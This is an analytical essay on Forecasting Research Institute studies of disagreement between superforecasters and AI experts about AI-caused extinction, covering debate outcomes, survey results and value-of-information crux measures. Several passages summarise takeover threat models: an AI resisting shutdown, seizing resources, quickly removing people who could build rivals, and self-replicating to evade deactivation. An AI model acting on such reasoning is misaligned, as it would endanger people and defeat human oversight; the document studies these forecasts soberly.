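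After the tournament, the institute asked 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without it. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, the medians were 3% and 7%. The ratio between the groups thus fell from about 9 to 6 and then to a little over 2. Part of the dispute seems to be about when powerful AI arrives and how long any disaster would take. (The survey gave no detailed definition of extinction, so the comparison with the tournament's own question is inexact.)

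The groups also had similar priorities. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only in the final survey, when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was spending anything yet. Someone who thinks nuclear catastrophe is twice as likely as AI catastrophe can still believe that the next dollar should go to reducing AI risk, if other people have neglected it.

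For AI, too, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of predictors, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This is limited evidence for the lower estimates, since the experts' median comes from only five people. Superforecasters were also better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, whose views many of them already knew from years of discussing forecasts together.

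### What the debate changed

Most of the arguments were familiar. Participants worried about AI pointed to rapid recent progress and argued that a system might resist being switched off or use up resources that people need. They named engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as ways it could cause a catastrophe. Skeptics answered that predictions of advanced AI had a poor record, that people would refuse to give AI control of critical systems, and that millions of people live in remote places where an AI would have little reason to hunt them down.

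After months of debate, few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The estimates that did change mostly fell. A superforecaster who compared the stages in the full results noted that superforecasters became more skeptical about AI risk during the debate, moving away from the experts. The gap still narrowed somewhat because the AI experts lowered their estimates too. The general existential-risk experts showed no clear pattern. The superforecasters may have persuaded the AI experts a little, but the experts might also have lowered their estimates just by thinking for longer, and the tournament had no group that reconsidered without debating.

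The results for AI extinction include 88 superforecasters and about 70 experts, but only 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished the tournament. So at least 16 of the superforecasters and roughly 30 of the experts counted in the results left early, some perhaps before they had met anyone from the other side. A debate they missed could hardly have changed their forecasts, and including them would make the medians look more stable than the opinions of those who stayed. The institute's finding about its most active participants is therefore better evidence than the medians.

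Karger told his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, that there was too little data to measure convergence on the shorter-range questions, and called this a flaw of the project. Many people answered those questions only late in the tournament, so they had no early forecast to compare. The AI experts' median for the cost of the largest AI training run fell from $10 billion to $180 million, but only two AI experts answered a similar question about computing power. With samples that small, a few people joining or leaving can move a median enormously.

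In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They argue that it is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the results. In support, they observe that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range AI forecasts would be.

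Neither observation settles the matter. Someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024, so the first pattern would appear even without bias. The second is stronger evidence because it is a measurable mistake about what the other participants had forecast. But it may show only that worried people spend their time with other worried people, and they can misjudge how common their opinion is without being wrong about the risk.

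### What participants remembered

Participants who wrote about the tournament, mostly in online comments, described it as too demanding. One reported spending 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on old notes. Other people's notes seemed hasty and were tiring to read.

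Tiredness mattered most when the two groups met. According to one participant, they had been working for months by then, and the organizers had dropped the first team stage's requirement to post in the forum. The same participant thought other causes were more important, including biases on both sides, and wondered whether strong team identities had produced "tribal stubbornness".

Damien Laird doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects. He had often changed his mind in conversation, but couldn't recall that happening in a thread where people reply hours or days apart. Throughout the tournament he wanted to set up a chat server and hold calls. He acknowledged that calls would have been harder to organize and would have made the discussion harder for researchers to analyze.

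The superforecaster who compared the stages thought discussion stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. The same forecaster found that reading other teams' write-ups added almost nothing and that there were too many questions to examine any one properly. Another participant remembered that the best discussions were in the later stages. Each person saw only a few of the teams, so both accounts could be accurate for the teams they saw.

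One of the experts recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly with arguments they hadn't considered and partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions. The superforecaster had one success with a skeptic who thought that machines could not understand cause and effect. The superforecaster mentioned the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the skeptic began to think the problem might be solvable. The superforecaster suspected that the skeptic had other objections that never came up.

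A stranger case involved natural risks, which were supposed to be uncontroversial. Someone pointed out that an alien invasion might count as a cause outside human control, and after a long delay, the organizers confirmed that it would. The superforecaster then raised their forecast of extinction by such causes from 0.01% to 2%. The group median stayed tiny, so the headline results don't show this change.

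Other comments cast doubt on the quality of the forecasts. One participant saw people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and saw a forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. Another claimed to have been counted as a superforecaster without being one. These are anecdotes from anonymous commenters, and a few careless answers would barely affect a median of 88 people, though they could distort a median of 12 more.

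### The Unjournal's evaluation

The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research outside the journal system, commissioned two anonymous reviews of the institute's original report: *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). EconPapers lists David Reinstein and Anca Hanea, who also worked on the IDEA protocol, as co-authors of the summary of these reviews. The summary's main points appear in *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the report with the later journal article that The Unjournal asked Anthropic's model Claude to write. This AI-written comparison is unverified and should be read with some caution.

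The reviewers' main criticisms were statistical. They thought that the confidence intervals did not properly capture the uncertainty, that the researchers had not estimated how forecasts depended on one another, and that the methods for combining forecasts were inappropriate. The superforecasters' 95% interval for total extinction risk illustrates the first criticism. Its upper end was only about twice its lower end, but the interval describes how much the median might vary with a different sample of similar people. If a thousand forecasters all wrote 1%, the interval would have zero width even if they were all wrong.

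This problem is worse after stage 2, because teammates had by then read each other's forecasts. Any method that treats the ten people on a team as independent will produce intervals that are too narrow.

The criticism of the methods for combining forecasts is less persuasive without a better alternative. The median at least protects the results from the careless answers that participants complained about.

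The reviewers also criticized the lack of training for participants. The summary includes further questions about whether the choice of experts was reasonable, whether the researchers dealt adequately with dropouts, and whether showing people earlier forecasts anchored them.

Karger and colleagues did not respond in writing to the reviews. Their article includes a replication package and a new discussion of the Delphi method, but less about dropouts than the original report. Journal reviewers may have asked for the same additions. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants were not necessarily anonymous after stage 1, and that this "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to change their minds when they have not defended a position in public. They suggest that a future tournament could encourage or require anonymous judgments at every stage.

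At least one participant had the opposite complaint. This person never felt any connection with the dozen or so teammates, who were mostly known only by anonymous usernames, and would have preferred teams of three to five. The two suggestions are compatible, because a small team can talk openly and still keep its members' forecasts private.

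## The 2023 collaboration on AI catastrophe

Critics of the 2022 tournament argued that so few people changed their minds because the two sides had barely engaged with each other. Rosenberg and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who doubted that even a smart person could absorb the arguments about AI in a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, had noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger accepted that the format might have been at fault. The organizers had not brought participants together in person, required them to hold calls, or had anyone find out why two particular people still disagreed.

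In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with one subject, 22 people and much closer supervision. Better contact between the two sides changed their views very little, which suggests that poor contact was not the main reason they had disagreed. Much of that change seems to have been caused by the news. The institute published the results in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

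### Two groups sorted by belief

The 11 skeptics had all taken part in the 2022 tournament and put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. They had also impressed the organizers or other participants with good written reasoning and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

For the other side, the organizers wanted 11 people who were likely to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 above 10%, where a catastrophe meant extinction or a near-permanent collapse. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Then they searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, including at the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. This was partly a response to the complaint that the 2022 experts had not been the best people to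 make the case for concern.

The organizers sorted people by belief, not by whether they were experts or superforecasters. Two experts were in the skeptical group, and several of the concerned participants had strong public records of short-run forecasting. A difference between the groups could come from expertise, forecasting habits, the social circles in which the organizers looked for concerned participants, or the choice of people who disagreed. Because participants were chosen for their beliefs, the groups' medians don't indicate what a typical AI researcher or superforecaster believes. To isolate the effect of expertise, a study would need a good number of concerned superforecasters and skeptical AI researchers.

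The two groups were also less sharply divided than their labels suggest. The concerned participants' first forecasts ranged from 4% to 65%, and the skeptics' from 0.0000001% to 3%. By the end, the lowest forecast among the concerned participants was 2.4% and the highest among the skeptics was 2%, so those two participants were much closer to each other than to most of their own group.

Several skeptics disliked being called skeptics. One, whom Rosenberg and colleagues give the pseudonym Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".

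### Eight weeks of contact

The skeptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that the funder's staff had recommended. Most of the debate then took place in writing on a private forum. Moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative.

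Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one person from the other side. The two summarized each other's views, then looked for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls, and a few pairs talked without a moderator. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

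The organizers asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid for up to ten. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, the most anyone could be paid for, while the median concerned participant spent 31. Most of that time went to reading, forecasting and writing. The 35 calls among 22 people come to a little over three hours per person, so even in this unusually intensive project, people spent only a small part of their time talking to an opponent.

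The preparation was also uneven. The assigned essays and visiting specialists gave the skeptics extra exposure to the case for concern, but the concerned group got no equivalent exposure to the case for skepticism. The project was therefore a better test of whether skeptics become worried when they hear the best arguments than of whether concerned people become less worried.

In one exchange on the forum, a skeptic with the alias Blake asked why an AI that was effectively immortal would hurry to kill everyone within a human lifetime when it could do so slowly. A moderator admitted that it was presumptuous to guess how such a system would think, but offered two reasons. The universe is expanding, so an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would lose some every year it waited. People who had built one powerful AI could also build a rival, which would be a reason to remove them quickly.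 This is a good answer to Blake's question, but the moderator was arguing the concerned side's case rather than refereeing.

### Could each side state the other's case?

In a survey at the end, the organizers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues then grouped the answers and compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

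| Argument | Whose argument | Did the other side list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out | Skeptics | Yes |
| Killing everyone is very hard | Skeptics | Yes |
| The case for danger is theoretical, with few real examples | Skeptics | Yes |
| People will probably learn to control AI | Skeptics | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI would want to harm people | Skeptics | In part |
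| 2100 is too soon | Skeptics | In part |
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | Concerned | No |
| Past events are a poor guide to something this new | Concerned | Yes |
| AI is progressing fast | Concerned | Yes |
| AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown ("instrumental convergence") | Concerned | Yes |
| Nobody knows how to align AI with human goals | Concerned | Yes |
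| Competition will make developers careless | Concerned | Yes |

These are good summaries. Blake even wrote some of the concerned side's arguments in character, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

The one clear omission is important, as a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's own post about the project. If four independent safeguards each have a 30% chance of failing, a catastrophe that requires all four to fail has a probability of $0.3^4$, or about 0.8%. If a single failure is enough, the probability is $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 76%. Two people could therefore agree about how likely each safeguard is to fail and still be on opposite sides of this debate. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi called the two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure".

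But the omission doesn't show that the skeptics had missed the point. Teshi had made it in writing, and another concerned participant had raised it with Blake on a call. Only one concerned participant is quoted as naming it in the survey, so the skeptics may have left it out because they thought other arguments were stronger. They did include the argument, rarely made by the concerned group itself, that people should prepare for an extremely dangerous outcome even if it is unlikely.

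The survey was also a fairly easy test. The organizers judged the summaries themselves and did not ask participants whether they felt understood. They also compared whole groups, so a few people who had misunderstood the other side could go unnoticed. A stricter version would have required the other side to approve each summary, or mixed the summaries with genuine statements to see if anyone could tell them apart.

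Participants mostly thought well of each other. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some participants complained that the other side misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence that misunderstanding was not the problem as "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, and "moderate" seems right.

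### How far the forecasts moved

Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians therefore shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, or by about 20%. In log-odds, the gaps at the start and end were

$$\ln\frac{0.25}{0.75}-\ln\frac{0.001}{0.999}\approx 5.81 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{0.20}{0.80}-\ln\frac{0.0012}{0.9988}\approx 5.34,$$

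a reduction of only about 8%. The two scales also divide the credit differently. In percentage points, almost all the movement was on the concerned side, but in log-odds the skeptics account for nearly 40% of it.

Even these small shifts are fragile, because each depended on one person's change in forecast. The middle participant in the concerned group went from 25% to 20%, and without that change the group's median would still have been 25%. The skeptics' median likewise depended on one person who went from 0.1% to 0.12%. The skeptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group.

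Individual forecasts are more informative. Five concerned participants and one skeptic finished where they started. The other 16 gave these reasons:

| Group | Start | End | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 55% | AI might take over without wiping people out |
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | Growing public awareness of AI risk, which makes a slowdown easier to coordinate |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
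| Concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | The record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out related species was less bleak than expected |
| Concerned | 21% | 18% | The first forecast had left out regulation |
| Concerned | 4% | 2.4% | None |
| Skeptic | 3% | 2% | Rose after a discussion of instrumental convergence, then fell because regulation might stall AI |
| Skeptic | 1.5% | 1% | Consistency with answers to another question |
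| Skeptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | The period before AI is clearly dominant could be dangerous, and AI might not care about people |
| Skeptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | The first forecast had been hedged upward |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.12% | AI's development is uncertain, and people may rely on it too much to restrict it |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | A collapse that led to extinction after 2100 would count; AI developers were worried |
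| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | None for the fall, followed by a small rise because most people's forecasts were higher |
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 0.07% | 77 years is a long time |
| Skeptic | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | Any future revision would probably be upward |
| Skeptic | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | Typing error in the first forecast |

All six concerned participants who changed their forecasts lowered them, and Rosenberg and colleagues attribute three of those changes (60% to 30%, 25% to 20% and 21% to 18%) to policy responses. These three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the six lowered their forecasts in total. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and regulators and the public were starting to react. The participant who went from 60% to 30% cited a public statement on AI risk by most of the field's leading figures.

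So the news did more than the skeptics to reassure the concerned side. The two influences can't be fully separated, though. The person who went from 21% to 18% attributed the change to thinking more deeply about regulation, which the project may have prompted. The skeptics had also been arguing that society would respond to the danger, and hearing that argument may have made people pay more attention when governments did respond. A comparison group that followed the news for two months without debating anyone would have helped to separate the two effects.

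Debate and reflection changed a few forecasts. The participant who went from 65% to 55% credited the forum and the project's quick forecasting exercises. The most worried skeptic raised their estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence after talking to someone who saw more danger than the skeptic had expected. The skeptic later decided that regulation was likely to hold back open-source work, and ended up with a lower forecast than before.

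During a call, a skeptic who had put the risk at 1 in 100 million asked how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, and answered about 50%, with the change almost certainly upward. Someone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, because today's probability ought to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold in future. The skeptic multiplied the forecast by ten, and later by ten again, the second time "with frankly very little in the way of logic", which brought it to 1 in a million. The change was tiny in percentage points, but in log-odds it was the largest in the study, apart from the corrected typing error.

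The looser 2022 tournament seems to have narrowed the gap between AI experts and superforecasters more than the 2023 collaboration did. Karger told Rodriguez that in private first forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points and by 18% in log-odds, compared with 20% and 8% in 2023.

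This doesn't mean that better contact made people more stubborn. Many of the experts dropped out in 2022, and Karger puts little weight on that convergence. The 2023 organizers also picked people whose views were unusually firm and far apart. The skeptics had already spent months in the earlier tournament, so any argument that could easily change their minds had probably done so by then. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that the tournament failed because its format was too casual.

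Karger thinks more time would not have helped much either. He says there is no evidence that participants would have agreed after spending 1,000 hours on the project, but nobody has tried this. The institute has suggested a more demanding future version, in which a few people who work well together would meet in person and have a team of researchers to help them.

### Agreement over a thousand years

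The two sides came much closer together in a survey that one of the participants had suggested. It asked about a wider range of bad outcomes and a much longer period. An outcome counted as bad if AI, or people using it, did any of the following:

- caused human extinction, whether deliberately or by accident
- cut the human population to less than half its 2023 level
- left people very unhappy, with the typical country scoring below 4 out of 10 for life satisfaction (the median country's recent score was about 5.7)

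| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the last row that the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a severe outcome within 1,000 years and the skeptics a 30% chance. The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% rather than 30% because the medians of separate answers don't necessarily sum to the median of the total. The concerned group put nearly all of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics put most of theirs after.

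This agreement comes from two changes: counting more kinds of disaster and extending the period to 1,000 years. The final forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, a gap of 5.3 in log-odds or 20 percentage points. In the survey, counting more kinds of disaster by 2100 reduces the gap to 1.9 in log-odds but widens it to 27 percentage points. Extending the period as well reduces it to 0.4 in log-odds and 10 percentage points. The disagreement therefore looks mostly like one about which disasters were likely if the gap is measured in log-odds, but like one about when they would happen if it is measured in percentage points.

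The two groups also worried about different outcomes. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's largest fear was that AI would deliberately cause extinction. Its median probability for this was 12%, compared with about 0.02% for the skeptics. The skeptics worried mostly about very low well-being this century. They gave a 4% chance that it would be caused mainly by people misusing AI, for example to build a surveillance state, and a 2.5% chance that it would happen without anyone intending it.

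Rodriguez took the 1,000-year figures to mean that even the skeptics weren't confident things would go well, and just expected them to take longer to go badly. That is a fair reading of the totals, but the survey did not separate the outcomes after 2100, so the skeptics' 30% could be mostly extinction, mostly dystopia, or a mixture. This matters because policies that would reduce the risk of rogue AI in the 2300s might not prevent a surveillance state.

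The concerned participants were more optimistic than the skeptics about what would happen if AI didn't kill everyone. Their median forecast was a 38% chance that by 2100 people would have powerful AI and very high well-being, above 8 out of 10, compared with 13.5% for the skeptics. The skeptics gave a 25.5% chance of well-being between 4 and 8, compared with 10% for the concerned group. Karger describes this as a disagreement about variance, with the concerned group expecting AI to be either wonderful or terrible and the skeptics expecting something less dramatic.

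The two groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The groups disagreed, however, about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The skeptics' median answer was 2450, with three saying it would never happen, and the concerned group's was 2045. Some participants did not think this displacement would necessarily be bad. The groups also disagreed about economic growth. The concerned participants gave a median chance of 43% that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. The highest skeptical forecast, 11.2%, was below the lowest concerned one, 15%.

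Rosenberg and colleagues looked through the skeptics' written reasons and called three of them to learn how they thought AI could outperform people at almost every kind of mental work by 2100 but take another 350 years to become the dominant force. Some expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others thought that AI would need physical abilities to accumulate power, and that these would develop more slowly than mental ones. Another reason was that AI might run short of useful training data. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of its cost, a coordinated decision or some other reason. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

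On a call with a concerned participant, a skeptic with the alias James argued that it would take a long time to build an AI that could surpass people, more time for it to become misaligned, and still more for it to try to kill everyone. James's view of the risk would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

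## Measuring how much a question would change minds

For the 2023 collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues judged a crux by how much someone *expects* to learn from it, whereas people who argue about AI risk often call any event that would change their minds a crux, however unlikely it is. They called an event that would greatly raise someone's forecast a "red flag". For example, two escalating disasters caused by AI by 2030 would be a red flag for the median skeptic, whose forecast of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the question is a poor crux because the skeptics gave those disasters only about a 0.25% chance.

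### From 250 ideas to four

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas, mostly on the forum and in the video calls. Every two weeks, the organizers chose around 11, quickly turned them into questions and asked everyone for "flash" forecasts, which took about ten minutes each. That produced 33 flash questions. Four questions got fuller rules and about an hour of each forecaster's time:

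- Will world output grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070?
- Will AI cause two escalating disasters by 2030?
- Will the US government adopt at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by the end of 2030?
- Will an evaluator conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation?

Write $U$ for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and $C$ for a yes on the crux. Participants had already forecast $P(U)$. For each crux they added $P(C)$ and $P(U \mid C)$, but nobody asked them for the risk after a no. The organizers calculated it:

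$$P(U \mid \text{not } C) = \frac{P(U) - P(C)\,P(U \mid C)}{1 - P(C)}.$$

This saves time, but when the crux is likely, a small change in the forecast given a yes produces a large change in the calculated forecast given a no. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and the crux at 80%. If they say the risk would be 21% after a yes, the formula gives 16% after a no. If they say 24%, it gives 4%, and if they say 26%, it gives a negative probability. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent answers, about 2% of the total, but that check can't catch careless answers that are still mathematically possible.

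### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects their logarithmic score on $U$ to improve once they know the answer to the crux. Suppose their forecast is $p$ now and would be $q$ after they learn the answer. Judged by the new forecast, keeping the old one would cost them an expected penalty of $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$. Switching brings this down to $-q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$. The saving is

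$$D(q \,\|\, p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the forecast doesn't change, and it grows as $q$ moves away from $p$. VOI is its average over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C)\,\|\,P(U)\big).$$

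Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. In base-10 logarithms, which the study uses, the divergences are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so

$$\text{VOI} = 0.35 \times 0.0080 + 0.65 \times 0.0027 \approx 0.0045.$$

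That number means little by itself. To give it a scale, Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the VOI of a perfect crux, one whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For Alice, a perfect crux would be worth

$$-0.2\log 0.2 - 0.8\log 0.8 \approx 0.217,$$

which is the entropy of $U$, a measure of how uncertain she is. Her question is therefore worth 2.08% of the maximum. This sounds tiny for a question that would move her forecast by four to eight percentage points, but she is comparing it with an infallible prophecy. It would have ranked among the concerned group's best questions.

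The maximum VOI depends heavily on a person's starting forecast. It is 0.244 for someone at 25% and only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%, who is already nearly certain. Skeptics also can't expect large changes without contradicting their current forecasts. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The percentage of the maximum is therefore a better way to compare the two groups than raw VOI.

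### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much less they should disagree once they know the answer. For two forecasts $a$ and $b$, Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by adding the divergences in both directions, which simplifies to

$$J(a,b) = (a-b)\left[\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}\right].$$

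This is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds, so it combines the two scales that give such different pictures of the 2023 results. VOD is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement later:

$$\text{VOD} = J_{\text{now}} - \bar{P}(C)\,J_{\text{if } C} - \big(1-\bar{P}(C)\big)\,J_{\text{if not } C}.$$

The two people may disagree about how likely the crux is, so $\bar{P}(C)$ is the geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability. A positive VOD marks a *convergent* crux, and a negative one marks a *divergent* crux, which should widen their disagreement.

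In the study's example, Alice gives a 99% chance that AGI arrives and a 60% chance of AI doom, while Bob gives 1% to each. If AGI arrives, both will put doom at 60%. If it doesn't, Alice will stay at 60% and Bob will drop to about 0.4%. Their disagreement is 1.28 now and would be zero with AGI and 1.53 without it. Their odds on AGI, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, average to even odds, so their expected disagreement after the question resolves is about 0.765. The VOD is the expected drop in disagreement, which is about 0.52, or 40% of the current level.

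Neither Alice nor Bob would agree with that figure, though. Bob is almost certain that AGI won't arrive, so he expects their disagreement to grow to about 1.52, while Alice expects it to vanish almost completely. If two people with coherent forecasts give a crux the same probability, its VOD can't be positive, because each person's possible future forecasts must average out to their present one, and so neither can expect to move toward the other. A crux can therefore have a positive VOD only if the two people disagree about how likely it is, and the expected narrowing comes from one of them turning out to be wrong about it. Rosenberg and colleagues make a related point, that if a single question were likely to settle a big disagreement, the two people would already disagree less.

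### What would change each side's mind

The table gives the median VOI for selected questions, as a percentage of the maximum. All except the one about world output resolve by the end of 2030.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| World output grows by over 15% in some year by 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% |
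| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
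| AI solves a famous open math problem | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year or more on average | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For both groups, the best question resolving by 2030 was whether people they trust would change their minds. The median concerned participant would drop to 6% if three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, while the median skeptic wouldn't move. One skeptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The skeptics trusted other superforecasters somewhat. If the median superforecaster's estimate rose to at least 5%, the median skeptic would go to just 1%.

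Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a peer's change of mind as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. That makes sense, but it makes these questions less useful to anyone who wants to know what to watch for, because they don't specify what the alignment researchers and superforecasters would have to learn about AI before changing their own minds.

Questions about economic growth scored very differently. Whether growth would reach 15% in a year was the concerned group's most informative question, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecast. Some thought that growth this fast would prove people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would prove dangerous AI was close. The question of whether US growth would average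 4% up to 2030 had no value for the median member of either group. More than half of each group saw it as irrelevant to AI risk, and some pointed out that the US had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

Five other questions scored zero for both medians. They concerned AI-written articles and apps, mandatory testing of AI systems, political polarization over AI, and two versions of instrumental convergence. Both sides thought instrumental convergence was important, so those two questions probably scored zero because of their wording. One version required four peer-reviewed demonstrations, which a concerned participant thought would not be very difficult to produce.

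The groups' top questions look completely different apart from a shared interest in their own peers, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that investigating one side's uncertainties would do little to persuade the other. That conclusion holds for rankings by raw VOI. But when questions are ranked by percentage of the maximum VOI, the evaluator question comes second for the skeptics and is also among the concerned group's best, so the groups have more common ground than the raw rankings suggest.

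With 11 people in each group, many of these rankings could easily be due to luck. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned group's top two questions stayed near the top. The skeptics' question about superforecasters ranked above each competing question in about 75% of the samples, but the order of most of their lower-ranked questions was largely noise.

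Group medians also hide questions that matter a lot to one person. Rosenberg and colleagues took each participant's own best question and found that the median value of these questions was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. These figures are probably too high, because picking the highest of more than 30 mostly hasty answers favors answers that are high by mistake.

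Nobody asked the participants what they would think if several cruxes came true together. The values in the table can't simply be added up, because an AI that evades deactivation would also make several of the other events more likely. Three warning signs at once might also change participants' minds far more than the sum of their separate scores.

### The best shared crux

The evaluator question narrowed the disagreement most. It named ARC Evals (now METR), an organization that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, though a similar project's conclusion would also count. The question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, compared with seven for the runner-up.

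For the median pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, the numbers were:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise probability of the finding is 22.17%, and the VOD is 5.35% of the pair's present disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues reduce the 22.7-point gap by that percentage and get 21.48 points. (Averaging the two later gaps directly gives about 21.7.) The best shared crux should therefore bring this pair about one percentage point closer after seven years.

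Even that point depends on who is right about the evaluator. The expected gap stays at 22.7 if Yael's 31.5% is correct, but falls to 20.9 if Blake's 15% is, because Yael will probably be reassured when the finding doesn't appear. For the groups, too, most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned side becoming a little less worried if the answer is no. A yes would leave Blake and Yael further apart than they are today.

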